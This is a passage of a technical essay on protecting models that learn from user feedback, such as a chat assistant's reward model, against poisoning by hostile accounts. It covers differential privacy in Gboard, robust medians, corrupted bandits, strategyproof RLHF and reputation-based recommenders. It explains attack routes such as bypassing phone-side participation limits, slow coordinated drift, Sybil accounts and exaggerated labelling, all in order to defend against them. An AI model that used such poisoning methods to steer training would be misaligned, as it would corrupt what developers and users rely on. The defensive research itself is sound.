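Researchers measure how well an online learner does by its *regret*. This is the average loss of the models it actually used, minus the average loss of the best single model anyone could have chosen with hindsight. Kairouz and colleagues proved a bound on the regret of DP-FTRL. Without constants and logarithms, for *n* examples and *p* weights, it grows like

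1/√*n* + *p*^(1/4) / √(ε*n*).

The first term is the error from learning from limited data, and the second is the error added by the noise. With a million weights and ε = 1, the second term is 32 times the first. The learner needs 1,000 times as many examples to bring the second term down to the first term's current size, and about 59,000 times as many at ε = 0.017. The problem is easier when the loss is a squared error and the examples are random draws. A variant of the method then has a second term of √*p*/(ε*n*), which, with a million weights and ε = 1, equals the error from limited data after a million examples.

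These bounds require a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which language models don't have. They also guarantee only item-level privacy, and protecting whole users can be harder.

The general regret bound holds even if an adversary picks each example after seeing all the models so far, but it doesn't protect against poisoning. Regret includes the loss on the attacker's examples as well as on honest ones, so a model that fits the poisoned examples well can have low regret. Algorithms designed for corrupted rewards instead bound the loss on honest data.

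### A guarantee in daily use: Gboard

Google has used DP-FTRL in a product with millions of users. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, announced a model that predicts the next word for people who type Spanish in Gboard. To their knowledge, it was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal DP guarantee. Google trained the model, which had about 1.3 million weights, for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Each phone could take part at most once every 24 hours, and Xu and colleagues report that at least 313 rounds passed between two contributions from the same phone. One phone could therefore supply at most seven of the 13 million contributions.

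The guarantee was ρ = 0.81 for everything on one device. The US Census Bureau had chosen a weaker one, 2.63, for the 2020 census. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the conversion formula gives

ε = 0.81 + 2√(0.81 × 23.03) ≈ 9.4,

and e^9.4 is about 12,000. If a result has a 1 in 12,000 chance without a certain phone's data, the guarantee allows it to become certain with them. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, give a slightly lower ε of 8.9 for the same model, which still allows a factor of about 7,300. They write that the field considers an ε of 10 reasonable for privacy and an ε of 1 strong. As a limit on manipulation, a guarantee this weak says almost nothing. Clipping and the cap of seven contributions probably restrained each phone far more, but the formal guarantee doesn't show by how much.

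Google has since strengthened its guarantees, partly by combining updates from more phones in each round. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones and σ = 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and σ = 7. The noise in the average is the same, and the resulting models were about equally accurate. But σ is 13 times as large in the larger rounds, so ρ is about 168 times smaller if phones take part equally often. Privacy had little effect on how often people picked the deployed models' suggestions. Compared with their non-private predecessors, the private US English model had its suggestions picked 0.39% less often and the Brazilian Portuguese model 0.18% more often.

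Xu and Zhang report that a later Brazilian model reached ε = 0.994, with over 12,000 phones in each round and at most two contributions per phone. At that ε, one phone can change the odds of a result by a factor of up to about 2.7. But the bound for *k* phones is e^(*k*ε), so for 20 phones the bound allows a factor of about 430 million. McMahan and colleagues report that by May 2025 Google had replaced all of Gboard's federated language models with differentially private ones.

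Xu and colleagues state that the guarantee covers "well-behaved clients", meaning phones that follow the procedure, including the limits on participation. This is enough for privacy, since a phone that breaks the procedure doesn't weaken anyone else's protection. But an attacker trying to manipulate the model could modify a phone to bypass the timer that spaces out contributions, because the timer runs on the phone itself. Some of the models also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many phones' changes. With that method, each phone clips its own change, and the server can't check whether it did.

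The server also doesn't keep the information it would need to count each phone's contributions. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), the service discards IP addresses and other connection data before it combines the changes. To keep out botnets, it uses a token that certifies the phone's software without identifying the phone. A chat assistant's operator can enforce a cap more easily because its server receives ratings under account names.

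The guarantee also covers only one training run. A Spanish phone might have contributed to the 2022 model (ρ = 0.81), its 2023 successor (0.35) and a separate 2023 model that ranks candidate words during typing (0.89). Its total ρ would be 2.05, which makes ε about 15.8.

### Attackers who watch each new version

Most mathematical guarantees against poisoning assume that the attacker prepares all the poisoned data before training starts. An attacker who tests each new version of the model can do more harm. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives certificates that hold against such attackers. In its setup, the learner receives one data point at each step. With a fixed probability, that point comes from an attacker who knows the full history of the weights and can send anything within a permitted set. The certificate bounds the average harm over an unlimited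 number of steps.

The proof uses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible setting of the weights. Write θ for the current weights and θ′ for the next. For any choice of λ, the long-run average harm is at most the largest possible value of

average of λ(θ′) + harm(θ) − λ(θ),

taken over all weights θ and all permitted attacks. The bound holds because the changes in λ cancel over a long run, since each step's gain is measured from where the previous step ended. Their average approaches zero, which leaves only the average harm.

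A model with a single weight shows how this works. Each step moves the weight 10% of the way towards the newest data point. Honest points average 0, and the attacker supplies 1% of the points, with values of up to 1. Let the harm be θ itself, and choose λ(θ) = 10θ. If the attacker sends *z*, the average of λ(θ′) is 10 × (0.9θ + 0.1 × 0.01*z*) = 9θ + 0.01*z*. The whole expression is then

9θ + 0.01*z* + θ − 10θ = 0.01*z*,

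which is never more than 0.01. However cleverly the attacker adapts, the average weight can't end up more than 0.01 too high. The result depends on honest data pulling the weight back at every step. If the model simply added a tenth of each new point to its weight, nothing would cancel θ, and the attacker could push the weight up forever.

Bose and colleagues computed certificates for simple classifiers that tell two kinds of image apart, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They used the certificates to choose the step size and the strength of *regularisation*, a steady pull of the weights towards zero. They tuned these settings on pairs of classes such as the digits 4 and 9, then tested them on a different pair, 1 and 7. The attacks they tried always did less damage than the certified maximum.

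The researchers also tested reward learning, in which a chatbot's developer trains a model to predict how people will rate an answer. The data came from HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people had scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A language model called BERT turned each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 30 main directions. The reward was a weighted sum of these. With badly chosen settings, an adaptive attacker could do considerable harm, according to both the certificate and the actual attacks. Settings chosen using the certificate were more robust.

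Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work, but a real reward model can have billions of weights. Their certificate also covers only the average over time, so a system could satisfy it despite a brief but serious failure. The shares of poisoned data they tested were large for a service that caps each account's contribution. If every account contributes equally, poisoning 1% of the assistant's data would take 1,000 hostile accounts.

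### Small pushes in one direction

An attacker can also hide by sending changes that look normal every day but always point the same way. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a rule can limit attackers well in each single round and still let them ruin training by coordinating their changes over time. They proposed two remedies. Each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of only the latest one, and the server clips each contribution's distance from the previous round's result instead of its distance from zero:

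new result = old result + average of clip(contribution − old result, τ).

Suppose honest users' proposals for some weight vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker proposes 0.5 every day. Nobody could identify the attacker from a single day's proposals. After 100 days, honest users' averages have a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the attacker's average is still 0.5. If the old result is zero, clipping the averages at τ = 0.2 removes 60% of the attacker's push and affects about 5% of honest users.

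The method needs users who contribute often, because a new account has no history to average and someone who rates a few answers a month has very little. It also can't distinguish the attacker from an honest user who keeps reporting the same neglected fault. If the operator also wants differential privacy, the running average requires more noise, because each rating affects many rounds and the noise has to cover them all.

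### Policies for a model with no final round

An operator who wants a limit that lasts for years can let old feedback expire, give each account a yearly budget, or periodically restart the model from a trusted version. The table shows how far one account's own contributions can move the chat assistant's weights under each policy, at 0.00001 per contribution.

| Policy | After 1 year | After 10 years |
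|---|---|---|
| Daily cap only | 0.00365 | 0.0365 |
| Feedback expires after 90 days | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 30 contributions a year | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| Restart every 90 days | at most 0.0009 | at most 0.0009 |
| Yearly budget and restarts | at most 0.0003 | at most 0.0003–0.0006 |

To make old ratings expire, the operator can store each day's combined change to the weights and subtract it 90 days later. Deleting the ratings from the database is not enough, because the weights already reflect them. If the stored change already includes its noise, subtracting it causes no further privacy loss. But the subtraction does not remove the effects of honest users' reactions to the poisoned model in the meantime. Useful lessons expire too, so users would have to report the same wrong medicine dose every few months.

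A yearly budget keeps each account's ρ at 0.6 a year with σ = 5, but an attacker can use up the whole budget in one month, so it doesn't help enforce the operator's 30-day limit. People who use the assistant every day also run out by the end of January and can't correct a mistake that appears in June. A lifetime budget would stop the drift completely, but the model would then learn more and more from new accounts, which the operator knows least about.

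Of these policies, only restarts also remove the effects of other users' reactions from the weights. Gboard comes close to restarting, since Xu and colleagues started each model from public web text and trained it for a limited number of rounds, instead of continuing indefinitely from a model that users had already shaped. The "tree restarts" in DP-FTRL reset the stored sums but keep the model, so they are not restarts in this sense. A restart also discards what honest users have taught the model, and replaying their old ratings would bring back the old poison as well.

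Deciding which version to trust is also hard. A recent version may contain months of slow drift even if it passes every test, and an old one lacks many honest corrections. The safest choice is a version from before the model learned anything from users, if the operator has the resources to retrain it on later updates every 90 days.

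## Replacing averages with medians and trimmed means

With clipping and noise, the system still averages users' inputs, so every hostile account that sends data shifts the result a little. An operator can also switch to *robust aggregation*, which combines inputs using a rule, such as a median, whose result a minority of users cannot shift arbitrarily far.

Suppose that 100 users each propose a value for one weight. The 95 honest proposals average 0.6, and five attackers propose 10. The mean is

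(95 × 0.6 + 5 × 10) / 100 = 1.07,

which is higher than almost any honest user wanted. The *median*, the middle value when the proposals stand in order, stays near 0.6. If the honest proposals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attackers move the median from 0.600 to about 0.607, and they would do no better by proposing 10,000. Clipping at 1 would give 0.62.

A *trimmed mean* discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Discarding five at each end here gives about 0.611. This is slightly too high because the trimming also removes the five lowest proposals, which were honest. A trimmed mean uses more of the data than a median, but it fails once attackers outnumber the values discarded at one end, while a median fails only when attackers make up half of the users. With six attackers, one attacker's proposal of 10 would remain and raise the trimmed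 mean to about 0.72.

Neither medians nor trimmed means suit every kind of feedback. A median limits one user's influence well when honest users give similar answers, but badly when they are almost evenly split between two answers. Suppose 51 users give a thumbs-up, counted as 1, and 50 give a thumbs-down, counted as 0. The median is 1. If one user switches from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the median drops to 0, while the mean drops by only about 0.01.

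### Why a million weights are harder than one

The simplest way to extend the median to a whole update is to take it separately for each weight, but small errors then add up. Suppose that 5% of 100,000 users attack and shift the median of every weight by 0.0066, as in the example. No single weight looks wrong, but over a million weights the total shift has a length of 6.6, about 20 times the random error in an average of the honest users alone.

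Taking the median of each weight's updates separately can also discard changes that users want. If three users propose the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each entry is 0 and the model doesn't change. The mean would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which applies a third of each user's change. Feedback on different subjects may well affect different weights, so this could happen often in a language model.

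Statisticians have therefore developed estimators that treat each user's proposal as one point in a space with many dimensions. A small group can pull the average far in some direction only if its points lie far out on one side, and this increases the spread of the data in that direction. The estimator searches for directions with too much spread and gives less weight to the points that cause it. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits*, quote a guarantee for one such method. If a share α of the points is hostile, with α below a third, and honest points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the length of the error is at most a constant times

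σ√α,

however many dimensions there are.

The number of users needed grows roughly as *d* log(*d*)/α, where *d* is the number of dimensions and α is the fraction of users who are attackers. For a million weights and 5% attackers, that is about 280 million users, ignoring constant factors. The chat assistant's 100,000 users are enough for about 750 weights, so its operator could not use this method on a language model, but might use it on a small model that predicts users' ratings.

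### Bandits and a budget for false ratings

The strongest guarantees for learning from hostile users concern *bandits*, programs that use rewards to learn which option to show. In a *contextual* bandit, the best option depends on the situation. The chat assistant might choose among 10 styles of answer for each of 20 kinds of question, and learn from the ratings. It sees a rating only for the style it used, so it must sometimes try worse styles to learn that they are worse. Regret here is a running total instead of an average. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) measures it against the reward the program could have collected if it had known the true average rewards from the start.

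One way to describe an attack is by a *corruption budget*, *C*, the sum of the sizes of all false changes to rewards. A thousand ratings falsely changed from 1 to 0 make *C* = 1,000. Early algorithms had regret that grew with *C* multiplied by a function of time. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, brought this down to a sum. For *K* choices and a reward that is a weighted sum of *d* known features, their regret grows like

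*d*√*K* + *dC*,

leaving out constants and logarithms. No algorithm can do substantially better on either term, and *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) also describes this bound as optimal.

Their method relies on the fact that a false rating does most damage where the program has little other data to contradict it. The program therefore gives each rating the weight

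min(1, *h* / uncertainty),

where the uncertainty measures how little the earlier data reveal about the displayed option, and *h* is a threshold. A false change of size *c* could pull the estimate by up to *c* times the uncertainty. After weighting, it can pull by at most *hc*, so all the false changes together pull by at most *hC*. Choosing *h* in proportion to √*d*/*C* keeps that total about as small as the error from ordinary noise. Honest ratings of unfamiliar options count for less too.

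With a million choices and 10 features, the first term is 10,000, an average loss of 0.01 per choice. A thousand false ratings of size 1 double that loss. If 10% of the ratings are false, the second term is a million, a loss of 1 on every choice. Ratings run from 0 to 1, so this is already the largest possible loss and the guarantee rules nothing out. A fixed share α of false ratings can add as much as *d*α to the loss per choice, and further learning doesn't reduce it.

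The operator also has to know *C* or guess it. If the guess is too low, the regret may grow in proportion to *K*, meaning that the program may never learn. A guess of √*K* adds almost no regret when everyone is honest, but He and colleagues proved that any algorithm that does nearly as well as possible on honest data can fail completely once *C* reaches about √*K*. A persistent attacker soon reaches that level, because false ratings accumulate in proportion to time and √*K* grows more slowly. Without a cap, the chat assistant's heaviest user passes √*K* after two days. Twenty accounts limited to 5 ratings a day pass it within 50 days.

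A guarantee can hold even when *C* is unknown if the attacker must choose a lie for every option before seeing which one the program displays. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) describes bounds of this kind, including one that grows like *d*√*K* + *d*^(3/2)*C*. But *C* then includes the largest lie planned in each round, even if the attacker never tells it. An attacker who lies only when the assistant displays one rare answer therefore has a huge *C* despite telling few lies.

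Not knowing *C* can increase regret in simpler problems too. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) considers a seller learning what price to charge, and proves that no algorithm without knowledge of *C* can keep regret to the order of *C* + log *T* over *T* rounds with probability at least 1 − 1/*T*. Other recent work, such as *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026), assumes that the learner knows *C* and leaves the harder case of unknown *C* to future work.

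### When a fixed share of the users is hostile

Kwon and colleagues get much better results against a fixed share of hostile users by taking into account that a hostile user can lie about their own ratings but can't alter anyone else's. In their setting, a share α of users is hostile. These users know the algorithm and the whole history, can report any situation and any reward, and can coordinate. The honest users all have the same average reward for each of *A* options in each of *S* situations. Everyone uses the system about equally often. Kwon and colleagues ask how many interactions with each user the program needs to find a policy (a rule for choosing options) whose average reward for honest users is within *e* of the best possible.

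Taking a median over users requires knowing which user gave each rating. Suppose that honest users like style X 60% of the time and style Y 55% of the time, and that 10% of users are attackers who always reject X and always like Y. The overall rates are then 54% for X and 59.5% for Y, so Y appears better. Anonymous ratings can't distinguish this from a population in which everyone is honest and Y really is better. If each rating is linked to a user, and each user has rated X 400 times, most users' averages for X lie within 0.05 of 0.60, while the attackers' averages are 0. The median of the users' averages is still higher for X than for Y. The attackers could blend in by reporting an average of 0.57 for X, but then they would hardly move the result.

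#### The algorithm

When there are few situations, the program works as follows:

1. Divide the users at random into *A* groups and assign one option to each group.
2. Show every user their group's option *N* times, and compute each user's average reward.
3. Take the trimmed mean of these averages within each group.
4. Choose the option with the highest result.

If a single reward has a standard deviation of 1, a user's average over *N* rewards has one of 1/√*N*. By the guarantee for trimmed means, the error is then about √(α/*N*). Setting this equal to *e* gives

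*N* = α / *e*².

With *S* equally common situations, the program repeats the procedure for each one and needs *S* times as many interactions.

When there are many situations, a user seldom meets the same one twice, so a personal average for each situation would be mostly noise. The program instead displays options at random and builds one long list of estimates per user, with an entry for every pair of situation and option. It combines the lists with the high-dimensional estimator described above. This needs about *A*α/*e*² interactions per user. Taking whichever method is cheaper gives

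min(*S*, *A*) × α / *e*².

The full algorithm does not need to identify hostile users. It uses trimmed means for the *A* most common situations and the high-dimensional estimator for the rest. If a few situations make up most of the traffic, as they often do in recommendation, the requirement can fall to nearly α/*e*².

#### Why no algorithm can do much better

Kwon and colleagues also proved that every algorithm needs at least about

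min(*S*, *A*) × α² / *e*²

interactions per user. The proof compares two worlds. In the first, every user likes every option exactly half the time. In the second, honest users like the best option with probability ½ + *e*, and the attackers choose their ratings to hide this. With *e* = 0.02 and 5% attackers, honest users like the best option 52% of the time. If the attackers like it 12% of the time, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.50, the same as in the first world.

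When each user gives several ratings, the attackers have to imitate whole sequences. After *n* ratings of the best option, an honest user's sequence differs from fair coin tosses by about *e*√*n*. The attackers can hide this difference as long as it is smaller than their share of the users, α, so the two worlds look the same until *n* reaches about α²/*e*². The factor min(*S*, *A*) appears because the program has not yet identified the best option and so spends most of its interactions on others.

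The two bounds differ by a factor of α. The lower bound assumes yes-or-no ratings, while the algorithm's guarantee also covers rewards with occasional extreme values. Kwon and colleagues suggest that better estimators might close the gap.

#### What happens to the advantage of a crowd

The table applies these formulas to the chat assistant, with 20 kinds of question, 10 styles, 5% adversarial users and *e* = 0.02. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so its numbers show how the requirements scale but aren't forecasts.

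| Situation | Ratings per user, 100,000 users | Ratings per user, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from each user separately | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Pooling, everyone honest | 5 | Less than 1 |
| Pooling, 5% adversarial, algorithm of Kwon and colleagues | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Pooling, 5% adversarial, minimum for any algorithm | 63 | 63 |

At 5 ratings a day, an honest crowd could teach the assistant in a day. With 5% attackers, the algorithm needs 250 days, and judging by the lower bound, no algorithm could do it in less than about 13. Pooling still helps a lot compared with learning from each user separately, but having a hundred times as many users no longer speeds up learning, because a larger crowd brings proportionally more attackers. They all lie in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel their lies. Only more data from each user narrows the range in which attackers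 can go undetected. The one exception is unrealistic, since it requires more than 10²⁰ users, enough for the program to give every possible policy its own group.

In simulations with 20% adversarial users, Kwon and colleagues' algorithm outperformed both one that learned separately from each user and one that pooled all users' data. They also tested an algorithm designed for a corruption budget, which failed when a small share of users were adversarial. Their own algorithm requires an assumed value for α, the share of adversarial users. When they set α to 10%, the algorithm withstood any smaller share but began to lose its protection above 10%, so overestimating α is safer than underestimating it.

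A live service only roughly meets the paper's conditions. The chat assistant's heaviest user gives a hundred times as many ratings as the average user, and the program has to wait for its slowest users. It also has to show people randomly chosen options, including bad ones, for months.

### Labellers who exaggerate

Some users who aren't attackers also misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people who rate a chatbot's answers have a reason to rate strategically once they understand how the developer combines the ratings. A procedure is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

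*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a labeller can gain by misreporting when a method adds up everyone's estimated rewards. Suppose one labeller cares only about feature 1 of an answer and another cares only about feature 2. Answer X scores ½ on both features, and answer Y scores ¾ on feature 1 and 0 on feature 2. If both labellers are honest, the model picks X, because its total value is 1 and Y's is ¾. If the first labeller pretends to dislike feature 2 as strongly as the second likes it, feature 2 cancels out. The model then picks Y, and the first labeller's benefit rises from ½ to ¾. In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the learned behaviour almost arbitrarily bad.

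A median removes much of the incentive to exaggerate. Someone who wants a value of 0.8 can't raise a median of 0.6 by asking for 10, because 0.8 already counts as one answer above the median. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues estimates a set of reward weights, with margins of error, from each labeller's comparisons. It takes the median of each weight across labellers, then picks the behaviour with the best worst-case result as the medians vary within those margins.

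The protection is approximate because the method has to estimate preferences from a limited number of noisy comparisons. With *n* comparisons per labeller and *d* features, a labeller can gain at most about

κ√(*d*/*n*)

by misreporting. The factor κ is small if the labeller's comparisons cover the whole range of behaviour the model might learn. With 10 features and κ = 1, holding the gain to 0.1 takes about 1,000 comparisons per labeller, or 200 days at the chat assistant's average of 5 a day.

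Accuracy costs much more. With *k* labellers, the learned behaviour may fall short of the best possible average benefit by about

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*),

where the second term also depends on how well the data cover the best behaviour. The first term comes from using a median in place of an average, and it shrinks as labellers join. The second comes from estimating each person separately, and it grows as they join. With 10 features and 100 labellers, the first term is 0.32, and bringing the second down to 0.1 would take 10 million comparisons from each labeller. For a given *n*, this bound is lowest when *k* is near the cube root of *n*, so 1,000 comparisons each would justify only about 10 labellers. The bound may be pessimistic, since the best known lower limit, √(*d*/*n*), doesn't contain the factor *k*. As it stands, it suits a small panel of paid raters far better than a crowd of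 users.

Requiring exact strategyproofness can reduce performance even more. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best policy, however much data it has. The proof uses the classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by accepting approximate strategyproofness and assuming that the model can adjust each feature independently.

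Ordinary RLHF may already be strategyproof in one case. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that chooses answers at random, with the probabilities it learned from pooled labels. If the training questions match those asked in use, the model's average effect is the same as if it answered each question by picking a labeller at random and following that person's choice. If labellers, when honest, always choose the answer they prefer, lying can only make that answer less likely, so nobody gains by it.

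This changes if the choices are noisy. Someone who slightly prefers short answers might choose them in 60% of comparisons. By exaggerating the preference and choosing them every time, this person can raise the model's share of short answers by up to 0.4 percentage points when there are 100 equal labellers. People who already choose consistently gain little by exaggerating. This doesn't contradict the two-labeller example, because the model there always gives the answer with the highest total reward instead of dividing its answers among the labellers' choices.

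Strategyproofness alone doesn't limit how much influence one labeller can have. Under pooled training, a labeller who supplies more of the ratings has more influence, and someone who sincerely wants the chat assistant to endorse a falsehood can push for it without lying about their preferences.

### Honest minorities look like outliers

The main objection to robust aggregation is that it can reduce the influence of honest people with unusual needs even more than clipping does. In the earlier example, 90 users proposed +0.5 and 10 speakers of a badly served language proposed −8, for an average of −0.35. The median is +0.5, the same as it would be without those 10 users. More data doesn't help, because the median of such a population stays at +0.5 however many people take part.

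Kwon and colleagues make the same choice by defining "adversarial" users to include people who merely have different preferences, and their algorithm optimizes only for what the majority likes. They reply that good users need not be identical. If people's preferences differ only slightly, the program can first learn a common policy and then adapt it to each person. That helps someone who likes slightly shorter answers, but not someone for whom the common policy is useless.

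An operator could also take the median within each language and then average the medians, weighted by the number of users in each group. In the example, this brings the result back to −0.35, and a few attackers in either group still can't move its median far. But attackers can take over a small group more easily. Eleven hostile accounts claiming to use the minority's language would outnumber its 10 honest users.

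In *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) let the program find the groups itself. It starts by treating all users as similar, then separates any two whose ratings differ too much. It estimates each group's shared preferences with a method that, like that of He and colleagues, gives uncertain ratings less weight. It also estimates each user's preferences without this weighting and flags anyone whose estimate is too far from their group's. A fan of an obscure genre is therefore compared with other fans of it rather than with the majority. After enough interactions, anyone the program flags is very probably corrupt, provided that honest members of a group have identical preferences and that the groups differ clearly.

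The researchers measured detection by the probability that the program ranks a random corrupt user as more suspicious than a random honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They simulated corruption by reversing the chosen users' ratings early on.

| Data | After 200,000 rounds | After 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 0.599 | 0.855 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.65 | 0.85 |
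| Amazon (products) | 0.639 | 0.840 |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 0.452 | 0.628 |

The Amazon result answers the objection but also illustrates it. Wang and colleagues labelled reviewers corrupt if fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful". An honest reviewer with unpopular opinions could be labelled corrupt under this rule, so a detector that scores well on these data may partly be detecting unpopularity.

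Even a good detector will mostly flag honest users if attackers are rare. Suppose the chat assistant has 100 attackers among its 100,000 users, and a detector catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It flags 4,995 honest users, so more than 98% of flagged users are innocent. An operator would do better to reduce flagged users' weight, or have someone read their feedback, than to ban them.

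Wojtowicz and colleagues instead protect minorities by setting a floor, a minimum benefit for each person or each group. The developer chooses the behaviour with the highest average benefit among those that meet the floor. This gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The researchers tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Ordinary RLHF, a strategyproof method and plain maximisation of the average each left some people worse off than a model that answered at random. Floors prevented this but lowered the average benefit, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. The developer has to rely on users' feedback to learn how badly a behaviour would harm them, so a floor also rewards users who exaggerate that harm.

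## Letting users earn influence by being right

Caps, noise and medians give a new account the same influence as one that has supplied good feedback for years. An operator who can find out later which feedback was right can instead start everyone with very little influence and give more to people with a good record.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the Influence Limiter, a method for recommenders that Resnick and Sami had introduced a year earlier. The idea comes from prediction markets, where traders bet on an event by moving its price and make money if they moved it towards the eventual outcome. In the Influence Limiter, the "price" is the system's prediction of whether someone will like an item, and raters who improve it gain influence instead of money.

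### The Influence Limiter, step by step

The method makes predictions for one *target user* at a time, or for a group of users who all get the same recommendations. The operator chooses *n*, the number of fake accounts to withstand, and *c*, the total damage to accept from all of them together. Each rater then has a balance, which changes as follows:

1. A new rater starts with a balance of *c*/*n*.
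2. When the rater rates an item, the system works out how far that rating would move the prediction for the target user. It shrinks the move so that it can't increase the prediction's error by more than the rater's balance.
3. When the target user later rates the same item, the system measures how much the move reduced or increased the error.
4. It adds any reduction to the rater's balance and subtracts any increase.

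Suppose the prediction is the probability that the target user will like an item. The error is the squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the user likes the item and 0 otherwise. The prediction for every item starts at 0.5, and without limits a thumbs-up would move it to 0.9 and a thumbs-down to 0.1. A rater with balance *R* moves it a fraction *R* of that distance, or the full distance once *R* reaches 1. A full move can add at most 1 to the error, so a fraction *R* of it can add at most *R*.

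With *c* = 1 and *n* = 20, each rater starts with a balance of 0.05. Suppose the target user likes every item, so a thumbs-up is the honest rating. In the first round, an honest rater moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.52. The error falls from 0.25 to 0.2304, and the rater's balance rises to 0.0696. A hostile rater moves the prediction to 0.48, which raises the error to 0.2704 and lowers the rater's balance to 0.0296. The table continues the example and adds an attacker who rates honestly for three rounds before lying.

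| After round | Honest rater | Hostile from the start | Hostile from round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.097 | 0.018 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.011 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.006 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.253 | 0.004 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.344 | 0.002 | 0.027 |

The honest rater has full influence after ten rounds. The rater who is hostile from the start can do at most 0.05 of damage, however long the attack lasts. The patient attacker reduces the error by 0.084 in the first three rounds and increases it by 0.107 in the next three. This attacker's net damage is 0.023, and it can't exceed 0.05 either.

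Resnick and Sami call a recommender (*n*, *c*)-*robust* if no attacker with at most *n* fake accounts can cause more than *c* of immediate damage, summed over all items. The Influence Limiter meets this definition, under mild technical assumptions about the attack, because each account's harm exceeds its help by at most *c*/*n*, so the excess for *n* accounts is at most *c*. In the example, total damage of 1 equals the damage from making one perfect prediction completely wrong.

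This limit applies over the life of the system, whereas a daily cap resets each day and lets an attacker continue. It also holds whatever share of the raters is honest, while a median fails once attackers are in the majority. Resnick and Sami point out that rating honestly is the best way for a rater to gain influence.

### What honest raters lose

The drawback is that the system ignores much of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami proved that the Influence Limiter discards at most on the order of log(*n*/*c*) of information from each honest rater, in total across everything that person rates. They also proved that any (*n*, *c*)-robust system must discard about that much in the worst case, so a better design could reduce this worst-case loss only by a constant factor.

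The logarithm appears because influence grows by multiplication. In the example, each correct rating multiplies a small balance by about 1.4. With *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, a rater starts with a balance of 0.001 and needs 22 correct ratings in a row to reach full influence. With *n* = 1,000,000, the rater needs 43. Someone who is right only 70% of the time typically needs more than 80 ratings in the first case and more than 160 in the second. The bound exactly doubles, from ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 to ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, so protecting against a thousand times as many accounts doubles the information lost from each honest rater.

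Any robust system has to discard some of what honest raters contribute, because some accounts that guess at random will look like experts at first. If 1,000 accounts toss a coin for each yes-or-no rating, about one of them will still have a perfect record after 10 items. With a million accounts, one will probably still have a perfect record after 20. To avoid trusting these guessers, the system has to wait longer than that before trusting anyone, so it ignores real experts in the meantime. With unlimited accounts, some guesser will have a perfect record however long the system waits, so it would have to discard everything honest raters contribute.

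### How DSybil tolerates 10 billion fake votes

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009), in *DSybil*, seem to contradict this result with a recommender that withstands an unlimited number of fake identities over time. It recommends items that are simply good or bad, such as news stories or shared files, and uses only votes in favour. For each person it serves, whom the paper calls Alice, it keeps a separate trust score for every voter. All scores start at zero, and an item counts as well supported when its voters' combined trust reaches 1. With the paper's settings, each round works like this:

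1. Recommend any well-supported item. If there are none, pick an item at random.
2. If a randomly picked item turns out to be good, divide 0.5 units of trust among its voters who had none. Then double the trust of everyone who voted for it.
3. If an item turns out to be bad, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.
4. If a well-supported item turns out to be good, leave all trust scores unchanged.

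The last rule stops fake accounts from earning trust by voting for items that Alice would have received anyway. But it also allows what Yu and colleagues call choking, where attackers vote for a good item until it is well supported, so that honest voters earn nothing from it either.

Because new voters share a fixed amount of trust, a large crowd of fake voters can delay honest voters but can't shut them out. If 10,000 voters without trust support the same good item, each ends up with 0.0001 trust. An honest voter among them then needs 14 more doublings before their support alone is enough to make an item well supported. With 10 billion such voters, the honest one needs 34.

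The number of bad recommendations Alice should expect depends on a few active voters who share her taste. Let *D* be the smallest number of such people whose votes together cover a fraction *f* of the good items. Let *p* be the share of items on offer that are good, *W* the largest number of honest voters on one item, and *M* the largest number of fake voters on one item. Yu and colleagues proved that the expected number of bad recommendations is at most

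(1 + 2*p*)/(*p* × *f*) × *D* × log₂(4(*W* + *M*)),

with the logarithm rounded up. They also proved that no algorithm can do better than the order of *D* log *M*.

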